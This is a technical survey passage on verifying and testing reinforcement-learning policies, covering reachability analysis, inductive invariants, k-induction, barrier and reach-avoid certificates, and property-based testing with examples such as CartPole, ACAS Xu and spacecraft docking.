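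Dantas and colleagues describe another approach, in which the checker treats the language model as an oracle that might give any answer at any step. The checker doesn't need to query the model or make assumptions about its memory or randomness. But it must cover every possible answer, so a system that is safe only because the model gives good answers will fail the check.

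## Staying inside a safe set for a fixed number of steps

A program can't list every position of a cart as it can list the cells of a grid. Reachability analysis therefore moves whole sets of states at once. Suppose S₀ is the start set, π is the policy and f is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. The states the agent can be in after one more step are then

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

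If none of these sets up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, every run is safe for that many steps. Computers can seldom calculate the sets exactly, so they use over-approximations. The main difficulty is keeping the over-approximations small.

### One decision or many

A simpler check examines one decision at a time. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli give the example of a robot that should turn left if an obstacle is within 7 cm on the right and the other directions are clear. To verify this, a tool must show that the network scores "left" above "right" for every input that fits the description. The tool doesn't need a model of how the robot moves. Marzari and colleagues consider tools for single decisions the most mature in the field.

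As policy A showed in the corridor, though, decisions that are harmless on their own can add up to a failed run. The same risk arises with ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced a huge lookup table. Once a second, one of them advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Researchers have worked hard to check these networks' individual decisions, for example that they advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how quickly the turn changes the flight path and on what the networks advise a second later.

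Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Working backwards from the collision states, they computed which states one second earlier could lead there. They ran the networks on those earlier states to see whether they would give the advice that leads to the collision. To make this feasible, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the networks. They then refined the grid until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system.

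The one-step check can also be too strict, because a bad decision does no harm in a state that no run ever reaches.

### How a safe policy can look unsafe

Suppose the state is a single number x, each step changes it to x + u, and the policy sets u to −x/2, so every step halves x. Runs start with x between −1 and 1, and x must stay between −2 and 2.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. If x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, so x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5. At the next step u is between −0.75 and 0.75, and the bounds on x grow to −2.25 and 2.25, so the method wrongly classifies the policy as unsafe.

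| Steps | True bound on the size of x | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The bound of 1.5 combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the policy would choose u = −0.5 at x = 1. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) also notes that bounding a controller's output separately ignores all interaction between the controller and the system. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early tools for closed loops often had large over-approximation errors.

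### Tighter bounds and their cost

One remedy is to keep u as a formula in x. Substituting −x/2 for u gives x + u = x/2, which makes the bounds exact. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) uses this kind of substitution to capture the interaction between a neural controller and the system.

A neural network isn't a single linear formula, but straight lines can enclose it. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), which is called a ReLU. Suppose the policy pushes back only when x is positive, so u = −max(0, x)/2. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines gives

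0.75x − 0.25 ≤ x + u ≤ x − αx/2

With α = 1, the bounds on the next state are −1 and 0.5, which are exact. Plain intervals give −1.5 to 1. With α = 0, the upper bound would be 1, so the choice of α matters.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier applies such lines to every unit, working from the network's output back to its input. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation in training. The result is usually inexact because the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer.

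The shape of the sets can also cause error. Suppose a car's position p and speed v are both between −1 and 1. The car drives for one step to p + v, then reverses at the same speed and returns to p. A box stores separate ranges for position and speed, so after the first step it includes every combination of a position from −2 to 2 and a speed from −1 to 1. After the second step, its position range is −3 to 3, although the true range is −1 to 1.

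A zonotope avoids this error. It consists of a centre and a list of arrows, called generators, and contains every point you can reach from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. After the car's first step, the generators are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second generator changes position and speed together, so the effect of the speed cancels when the car reverses. Zonotopes are exact for linear motion, but nonlinear motion adds generators at each step, and tools have to merge some of them to save memory.

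For curved motion, some tools use Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that alternates between bounding the network with straight lines and tracking the system's motion with Taylor models until the network's next output.

The third remedy is to split the set and treat each piece separately. In the first example, if we cut the range of x into pieces of width w, plain intervals give a bound of 0.5 + w/2 after one step. Without splitting, w is 2 and the bound is 1.5. Two pieces reduce it to 1, and four reduce it to 0.75. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of every variable produces 16 pieces for four variables and 4,096 for twelve. Li and colleagues therefore recommend splitting only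 the variable that affects the bound most. Their verifier can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

Longer horizons make all of this harder. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, point out that following a neural policy for more steps is like analysing a deeper network, so the bounds become looser unless the tool splits more. They therefore train policies to be easier to verify, starting with a one-step horizon and lengthening it gradually, with a penalty whenever the verifier's bounds touch the unsafe set. Where one policy can't cover the whole start set, they train separate policies for different parts of it. In five driving and drone tasks, they proved safety for horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods had. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026)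 instead combines forward analysis from the start set with backward analysis.

### Verifying and repairing tree policies

Decision trees suit reachability analysis because each question in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, for instance whether the pole's angle is above 0.02. Such questions cut a box into smaller boxes, and within each of these the policy always takes the same action. König and colleagues use this in VESPA, which verifies a tree and then retrains it where the proof failed. For CartPole, the verifier works as follows:

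1. Start with one box that contains all the start states.
2. Cut each box at the tree's thresholds.
3. Apply the tree's action to each piece, and use interval arithmetic to find a box that contains the result.
4. Discard any box that lies inside another box with the same action.
5. If a box extends outside the safe set, stop and report the number of steps proved safe. Otherwise, return to step 2.

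Step 3 adds little error, since the median box was at most 0.02% wider in any direction than it should have been. But if a box extends even slightly past a threshold, step 2 cuts off a sliver and gives it a different action, and the verifier then follows a move that the real policy may never make. For 18 policies, the researchers took the part of the start set that led to the first violation, cut it into 16 pieces and verified each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece got safely past the step at which the verifier had reported a violation. The reported numbers of safe steps are therefore often too low.

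When the verifier finds a violation, VESPA reverses the last 10 recorded actions to find the region that the box came from. Retraining from the unsafe state would be useless, because by then the pole has already tipped too far. Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions and half start normally. A retrained tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps.

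König and colleagues ran this loop 48 times on CartPole, with up to 11 rounds of retraining. They also ran a control that was identical except that every training episode started normally.

| CartPole | Before | VESPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Runs that ended because memory ran out | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

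Much of the improvement thus came from further training and from keeping only the trees that verified well. The counterexamples sped up the improvement, since VESPA reached a mean of 85.1 steps after two rounds and the control needed ten rounds to match it. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 matched pairs and behind in 5. The final difference is harder to judge because many runs hit the memory limit, and more of those runs used VESPA.

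No tree was proved safe for the full 200 steps. At CartPole's usual rate of 50 steps per second, 92.7 steps is less than two seconds of balancing, although earlier work on tree policies had proved only 10 steps. The loss of return is also a drawback. König and colleagues suggest that it arose because retraining episodes ended at step 200, whereas the return counts up to 500 steps. A tree can therefore be proved safe for more steps at the start of a run but balance worse later.

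The starting trees were not typical either. The researchers excluded 13 training seeds because the verifier ran out of memory before finding any violation, which left no counterexamples to work with.

The results for MountainCarContinuous were more complete. This task has only two state variables, position and speed, and the researchers used zonotopes because the two are closely linked. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a policy within five rounds that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start position. The control did so in 46. The evidence that the counterexamples help is weaker here, as VESPA ended ahead in 13 matched pairs, behind in 5 and tied in 42. But the proofs did not reduce return, and they cover the whole start set, whereas related earlier proofs covered only 15–30% of it.

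### How far the tools get with neural networks

Neural networks are harder to verify because the boundaries between their actions can run at any angle. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) note in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* that networks with a fixed list of actions tend to amplify over-approximation errors. They convert such a network into a tree that makes exactly the same decisions, though each test in the tree may combine several variables. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster on MountainCar, but only twice as fast on CartPole.

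The best recent comparison of verification tools comes from a yearly friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 kinds of closed-loop system with neural controllers. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the properties.

| Task | State variables | Decisions per run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
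|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Keep a double pendulum within limits | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 14 min |
| Drive round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 7 min | 2 min | no proof |
| Drive round an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | no proof |
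| Limit a spacecraft's speed while docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a start set 100 times narrower in each of six variables. The docking task has four variables and fairly simple motion, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated runs looked stable, yet CORA's computed sets grew out of control.

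The two navigation rows show how much training affects verification time. The robust controller learned from sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary one.

The competition's CartPole task lasts 500 decisions, and only CORA reported a proof. The proof took just under four minutes and covered a start set with 40% of the intended width in each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the intended volume. König and colleagues reached a much shorter horizon, but on a different task. Their trees can only push left or right at full strength, so a small error can reverse the push, whereas the competition's controller can vary the strength of its push.

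All the competition's networks had at most five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons, though tools can analyse much larger networks on their own. Between 2025 and 2026, the tools mainly got faster. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools could prove or refute almost the same properties as before.

### A proof about a model

Like a probability from model checking, a reachability proof applies only to the model, and a small modelling choice can reverse the verdict. In the competition's single-pendulum task, three tools modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum swings into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, modelled the network as updating continuously and found a run that arrives too late. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different models.

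One answer is to add a disturbance to the model and prove the property for every disturbance up to some size. Suppose each step in the first example also adds an unknown push of size at most d. If the size of x is at most b before a step, it is at most b/2 + d afterwards. With d = 0.1, the bounds are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over the first three steps. Even with d = 1, which allows pushes as large as the largest initial size of x, the bounds are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they never exceed the limit of 2.

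The proof then applies only if d is at least as large as every push that occurs. If an engineer records 1,000 independent steps and never sees a push above 0.1, the engineer can conclude from the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, only that larger pushes occur in fewer than 0.3% of steps. At a rate of 0.3%, about 45% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such push. Choosing a much larger d is safer but makes the sets grow, until the tool can no longer prove anything. The competition's one explicit disturbance, in a car's acceleration, is at most 0.0001. A bound on small pushes also doesn't cover anything missing from the model, such as a pedestrian.

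Sensor errors can be treated like pushes. If the policy receives x + e instead of x, it sets u to −(x + e)/2, and the next state is x/2 − e/2. A sensor error of up to 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a push of up to 0.1. The effect can be much larger in a policy with only a few actions, because a tiny error near a threshold can change the action.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a wheeled robot. For each evaluated state, they computed every action the policy might take under bounded sensor error and checked whether these actions stayed within safety margins. Their own policy passed in 99.1% of states and collided in 1.7% of simulated runs. They also successfully used it to drive a physical robot.

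This still checks only single decisions, and the comparison policies show that passing it can mean little for whole runs. One policy trained without any safety constraint passed in 98.4% of states but collided in 15% of runs, while another passed in only 97.4% of states and collided in 4% of runs.

A failure in a simplified model can be more informative than a proof. Bak and Tran's assumptions all made the aircraft's task easier, so the collisions they found are strong evidence against the prototype. They also proved a rounded version of the system safe when they restricted the aircraft's own speed, but they checked for collisions only once a second. At the highest speeds the system is designed for, two aircraft flying head-on get 2,400 feet closer each second, and the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could collide between checks. To rule that out, a proof would also have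 to cover the states in between.

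## Staying inside a safe set for unlimited time

A reachability proof usually covers only a fixed number of steps. To show that a policy is safe for as long as it runs, a tool has to find a set of states that no run can leave.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every start state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in the set, the next step leads to a state in the set.

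Every run starts inside the safe set and no step leads out of it, so every run stays safe forever. The check only has to cover one step from each state in the set, however long the runs are.

Take the earlier system x + u with u = −x/2, in which x starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. Each step halves x, so states between −1 and 1 move to states between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes the interval from −1 to 1 an inductive invariant. Plain interval arithmetic, whose bound grew to 57.7 after ten steps, can prove this if we split the interval at zero. The computed bounds on the next state are then −1 and 1, which is just tight enough, and the error can't accumulate because the proof covers only one step.

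A condition can be true in every state of every run and still not be inductive. Suppose policy C for the corridor steps right from cells 2 to 5 but left from cell 1, into the pit, and runs start only in cells 2 to 5. No run reaches the pit, but "the agent is not in the pit" fails the one-step check because it is also true in cell 1, where the next step leads into the pit. Strengthening the condition to "the agent is in cell 2 or higher" makes it inductive.

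The stricter condition is easy to guess in the corridor. But Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) note in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the general problem of finding a useful invariant is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

### Assuming several safe steps in a row

Another option, k-induction, keeps the original condition but assumes more about the past. The checker shows that the first k states of every run are safe, and that k safe states in a row always lead to another safe state. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. For policy C, k = 1 fails because cell 1 is safe but leads to the pit. No cell leads to cell 1, so two safe cells in a row never come just before the pit, and k = 2 succeeds.

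On the slippery floor this stops working. The agent can slip in cell 1 any number of times before it steps into the pit, so there are safe sequences of every length that end badly. The stricter condition "cell 2 or higher" still works there. (A checker can also rescue k-induction by ignoring sequences that repeat a state.)

A failed k-induction check is inconclusive, because the counterexample may begin in a state that no run reaches. whiRL 2.0, a tool by Amir and colleagues, therefore alternates between k-induction and a search for real violations within k steps of a start state. It raises k until k-induction proves the property, the search finds a violation, or time runs out.

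The same method can prove liveness. If every sequence of k consecutive states contains a good state, then good states keep occurring forever.

### What k-induction found in network controllers

Amir and colleagues applied whiRL 2.0 to three neural controllers for computer systems. One of them, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network takes 30 inputs, three measurements from each of the last ten steps, and has one hidden layer of 48 units. They proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if conditions stay excellent and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. The first proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds, while the second used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Their previous tool could find violations but could not prove either property.

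Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, should lower the resolution before a download finishes if the connection is poor. Proving this with k = 1 took about 20 minutes, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to arrive. Earlier work had found a counterexample to the matching property for good connections.

DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. Earlier work had found cases in which it did not wait even though no resources were free. Amir and colleagues proved that these cases were not rare exceptions, because DeepRM's network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting when the queue is full of identical jobs, whatever resources are available.

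They also trained several copies of Aurora to a similar average reward and looked for the conditions under which each one wrongly failed to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest recent congestion reading was at least twice the lowest, while in others the failure depended on the absolute size of the readings.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) later used k-induction on a spacecraft that must dock with another. They could not measure progress by distance alone, because the craft sometimes moves away before it approaches. Instead, they proved that within k steps either its distance or its speed falls by some minimum amount. This took 71 proofs for different regions of the state space, with k between 1 and 12. The fastest proof took 0.02 seconds and the slowest took 72 minutes.

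The original controller, with two hidden layers of 256 units, had failed this check in many regions for every k the researchers tried. In one counterexample it flew steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round. The proofs succeeded only after the researchers cut the layers to 20 units and changed the reward to favour direct approaches.

The result shows that the craft eventually starts moving towards the target, but not that it docks. Mandal and colleagues left it to future work to prove that the craft keeps getting closer. For instance, a craft on an elongated orbit could slow down on the way out and come closer on the way back without ever arriving.

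### Polyhedra with chosen faces

Reachability analysis can also produce an inductive invariant. If the set computed for some step lies inside the union of the sets computed for earlier steps, no new states can appear afterwards. That union is then an inductive invariant, provided it contains no unsafe state.

Whether this ever happens depends on the shape of the sets. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses template polyhedra, whose faces point in directions that the user fixes in advance. For each direction, a solver calculates how far the next set of states could extend, allowing for every action the network might choose.

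Their cruise-control task shows why the directions matter. One car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy accelerates or brakes the car behind it.

- Rectangles bound each car's position separately, so they lose track of the gap between the cars and suggest a crash.
- Octagons also bound sums and differences, including the gap. But both cars keep moving down the road, so the new sets never fall inside the old ones.
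- A template designed for the task bounds the gap and the speeds but ignores where the cars are on the road. The sets then stop growing, and the proof succeeds.

The table gives the results with a limit of five minutes per policy.

| Task | Policies proved safe forever | Mean number of steps analysed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing (rectangles) | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
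| Cruise control with sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, 1,000 decisions per second | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, 50 decisions per second | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

Training episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps for the ball and the cars and 8,000 for the cart and pole, but the proofs cover every later step too. The proofs for the cart and pole required analysing only 100 steps or fewer on average. Bacci and colleagues conclude that these policies learned strategies that work for longer than their training episodes. The cart-and-pole requirement is easier than the one König and colleagues used, since it limits the pole's angle but not how far the cart rolls.

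They also interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety under sensor errors. That may be partly right, but a failed proof is inconclusive, so some of the other 17 policies may be safe too.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A tool can look for a certificate instead of building the set directly. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, and it proves the property if those numbers meet certain conditions. The ranking functions used for finite worlds are one example.

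A barrier function B proves safety by separating the states that runs can reach from the unsafe ones. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the conditions with three numbers, γ ≤ δ < η:

- B(x) ≤ γ for every start state x.
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x′) ≤ δ for every state x′ that can follow x.

The states where B is at most δ form an inductive invariant. For the system that halves x, B(x) = |x| works, with γ = δ = 1 and η = 2. Alavi and colleagues also give a version based on k-induction, in which the last condition assumes that B was at most δ for k states in a row.

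A Lyapunov function V proves progress towards a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the halving system, |x| is also a Lyapunov function, although x never reaches 0. To prove that a run enters a goal region, V must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step, as a ranking function does.

A reach-while-avoid certificate combines both ideas. In the form that Mandal and colleagues use, it needs numbers a > b ≥ m and ε > 0 such that:

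- V(x) ≥ m for every state.
- V(x) ≤ b for every start state.
- V(x) ≥ a for every unsafe state.
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ b.

V starts at b or lower and falls by at least ε per step, so a run can never reach an unsafe state. V also cannot fall below m, so the run must reach the goal within (b − m)/ε steps. Suppose the goal in the halving system is to bring x within 0.1 of zero. Then V(x) = |x| meets the conditions with m = 0, b = 1, a = 2 and ε = 0.05, which guarantees arrival within 20 steps, although no run actually takes more than four.

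Mandal and colleagues report that certificates of this kind gave both the safety and the liveness guarantee for the docking task. Several forms of reachability analysis failed on that task. One divided the state space into cells and looked for cycles among them, but kept finding cycles as the cells got smaller.

### A probability bound when the dynamics are random

With random dynamics, V may sometimes rise by chance, so the conditions apply to its average. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that runs reach the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least ρ, a positive, continuous function V must satisfy three conditions:

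- V(x) ≤ 1 for every start state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε, for every state x outside the goal with V(x) < 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 99%, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before a run can fail. V is never negative and does not rise on average, so it can reach 100 in at most 1% of runs. A larger share would by itself bring the average above 1. V is also expected to fall steadily by ε, which prevents runs from wandering forever.

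Suppose wind in the corridor blows the agent one cell left 10% of the time, and policy B's step right works the other 90%. Runs start in cells 3 to 5. Let V be 8 to the power (3 − c) in cell c, so V is 1 in cell 3 and 512 in the pit. A step right divides V by 8 and a gust multiplies it by 8, so the expected next value is 0.9/8 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9125 times the current one. V falls on average, so the policy reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − 1/512, or 99.80%. The exact probability from cell 3 is 99.86%.

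The bound can be much looser in practice. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, instead train a network to approximate the best achievable probability directly, and apply it to a drifting car with an eight-dimensional state space. Such an estimate can be closer to the true probability, but unlike a valid certificate's bound, it can also be too high.

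### Training a certificate against a verifier

For simple systems a person can write down a certificate. For a neural policy, researchers usually train a second network to be one, in a loop:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition.
3. Have a verifier check the conditions over the whole state space.
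4. If the verifier finds violations, add those states to the training data, retrain and return to step 3.

Retraining often changes the policy along with the certificate. The final proof then applies to the retrained policy, not the original one.

Badings and colleagues' verifier covers the state space with small cells and checks a stricter condition at the centre of each. If V is steep, it can change a lot within a cell, so the cells have to be tiny. High probabilities require a steeper V. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 at the start states to a million at the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. With this change and better estimates of the steepness, they verified policies at that probability. When a violation might be due only to a coarse cell, the verifier divides the cell before triggering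 more training.

Other methods remove the separate verification step. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) compute the worst possible violation in every cell and train the network to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach for barrier functions.

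### How far certificates scale

Kong and colleagues tested how the amount of computation grows with the number of state variables, using a family of random processes that can have any number of them. They compared the full proof with a method that takes less computation and checks the conditions only at random states.

| State variables | Time to prove a probability of at least 95% | Cells | Time with a million random states |
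|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 s | 607 | 92 s |
| 3 | 11 min | 7,319 | 93 s |
| 4 | 71 min | 61,228 | 31 s |
| 5 | 32 h | 342,208 | 31 s |
| 10 | not attempted | – | 94 s |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained policies and certificates together. For a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, changing from near-hover to forward flight, their method took about 23 hours and proved a success probability of 95%, and every simulated run succeeded.

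The sampling method reports probabilities of 99.9% or more, but these are valid only if the conditions hold throughout the state space. A million samples show, with very high confidence, only that the conditions hold in all but at most about 0.013% of it. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the volume is 41% as wide as the whole space, so the remaining region could easily contain a rare failure.

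Much larger systems can be certified if they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers a later one. In a monotone traffic network, for example, more cars on a road now never lead to fewer cars later. Alavi and colleagues used this property to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. The worst case in any box of states is its upper corner, so their method checks that corner instead of searching the whole box. The method also requires the unsafe states to lie at the high end, as with congestion. Most robots are not naturally monotone, so these figures don't carry over directly to balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft.

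Repeated structure helps in a similar way. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) describes certificates for lines of vehicles that follow one another. Training and checking a certificate from scratch did not finish for 30 or 300 vehicles, but a certificate for three could be reused for both with no extra computation.

A certificate may also need to change after deployment, for example when a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports an experiment with five such obstacles. Retraining the whole certificate did not succeed within two hours for four of them, while repairing it only near the obstacle took 14 to 68 seconds in all five cases.

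### Failed searches and unchecked certificates

Failing to find a certificate does not show that a policy is unsafe. Alavi and colleagues state a theorem that every safe system has a barrier function. One such function assigns 0 to every state that runs can reach and 1 to every other state. But that function may be too complicated for the chosen network to represent. In the set-based training experiments, a network with a single linear layer always produced a certificate for a linear system with four variables, but never for a system with exponential terms. Certifying that same system required deeper networks.

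The other objection, that a learned certificate is just another neural network and deserves no more trust than the policy, is correct if the certificate isn't checked. Manganaris and colleagues point out that training enforces the conditions only on sampled data, which may miss violations elsewhere. In every case study by Kong and colleagues, the certificate from ordinary training broke a condition in at least one sampled state. A certificate is useful because checking it is easier than checking the policy directly. The verifier has to check only single steps instead of endless runs, and its result holds however the network was trained.

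Engineers can also avoid learning a certificate. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE, in which engineers first use a theorem prover to show that any controller whose actions stay within certain limits is safe forever. A neural network verifier then only has to show that each of the policy's decisions respects those limits. The remaining weak point is the verifier, because the theorem prover may have to accept its result without checking it. Some theorem provers can already replay other automated solvers' proofs step by step, and *Vancomycert* suggests doing the same for neural network verifiers.

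## Property-based testing and fuzzing of policies

Proving a property requires describing the environment in equations or as a list of transitions. Many policies run in simulators that are too complicated for this, such as CARLA, which simulates city traffic. A tester can still run the policy in the simulator and check each run against the property, and the main decision is which runs to try.

### Generators, properties and shrinking

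Property-based testing began with ordinary programs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property that must hold for every input, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck may report the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after a single test.

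Randomly generated counterexamples are often long and hard to understand, so Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to try smaller versions of a failing input and keep any that still fail. Programmers now call this shrinking.

The value of a test depends heavily on its generator, the part that produces the inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. They generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones, but short lists are more likely to be in order by chance. In one run, 81 of the 100 remaining lists had at most one item, and an incorrect function could easily pass such a test. They solved this with a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

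A property-based test for policy A in the corridor takes only a few lines of code. The generator picks a start cell, and the property is that the run reaches cell 6.

```
function run(start):
    cell = start
    visited = []
    while cell is not 0, not 6 and not in visited:
        add cell to visited
        cell = the cell that policy A moves to from here
    return visited, followed by cell

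repeat up to 100 times:
    start = a random cell from 1 to 5
    if run(start) does not end in 6:
        for each cell c from 1 up to start:
            if run(c) does not end in 6:
                report run(c) and stop
```

If the generator picks cell 1 or 2, the run revisits a cell. The inner loop, which does the shrinking, tries the lowest start cells first, so the test reports the cycle 1, 2, 1 in both cases.

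The generator picks each cell equally often, so 40% of its picks fail. Twenty picks have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of missing the fault, compared with 44% when starts are drawn with the corridor's own probabilities. A property has to hold from every start, so testers can favour starts that are rare in use. If they do, the share of failing tests no longer estimates how often the policy fails in use.

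### What changes for a policy

The input to a policy test is a start state or a setting of the environment. In BipedalWalker, a simulation of a two-legged robot, the input is 15 numbers that describe the terrain. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it can be 66 numbers that set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Many simulators don't let users choose such settings, so *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool that adds this option and records the runs.

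Testing can be slow because each test is a whole run. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran only about 2,400 random tests of a driving policy in 12 hours, or one every 18 seconds.

Simulators derive their random events from a number called the seed. Unless the tester fixes it, the same start may fail once and pass the next time, so when a smaller case passes during shrinking, the tester can't tell whether it is harmless or passed by chance. But fixing the seed also narrows the test. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) fixed it for Lunar Lander, in which a policy lands a spacecraft, so every test used the same landscape. They knew of no way to fix all the randomness in CARLA, where other cars turn at random at junctions. When the randomness can't be fixed, the tester can repeat each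 test and record how often it fails.

A shrunk case must also be a legal start. In the corridor, a shrinker that prefers lower numbers could move the start from cell 1 to cell 0, which is the pit, and report a failure from a cell where no run starts. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain how Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, avoids this. Hypothesis shortens the sequence of random choices that produced an input, then reruns the generator on the shorter sequence. In their worked example, 25 coin flips produce a large tree that crashes a program, and shrinking leaves seven flips and a much smaller tree. The generator could have produced every shrunk input, so if it makes only cells 1 to 5, a shrunk case can never start in the pit.

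Shrinking can also lead from one fault to another, which the developers of Hypothesis call bug slippage. Suppose a policy shuttles between cells 3 and 4 and also steps from cell 1 into the pit. A shrinker that starts from cell 4 would report the fall instead of the cycle. Testers can prevent this by accepting a smaller case only if it fails in the same way. Hypothesis also saves failures and replays them later, which is useful after retraining. But Uesato and colleagues found with their humanoid that an agent can pass every case it used to fail and still fail others.

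### Guiding the search

A robustness score can greatly reduce the number of runs a search needs. Suppose start positions range from 0 to 1 and a policy fails only within a stretch one millionth wide. Random testing needs a million runs on average to find it. If each run also gets a robustness score that falls steadily as the start position approaches the failing stretch, the tester can try ten evenly spaced starts, narrow the search to the gaps on either side of the lowest score, and repeat, which finds the stretch within eight rounds, or 80 runs.

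This works so well only because the score has a single local minimum. The reward may not guide the search at all. In CartPole, for example, every run that lasts to the end earns the same 500 points, however close the pole came to falling.

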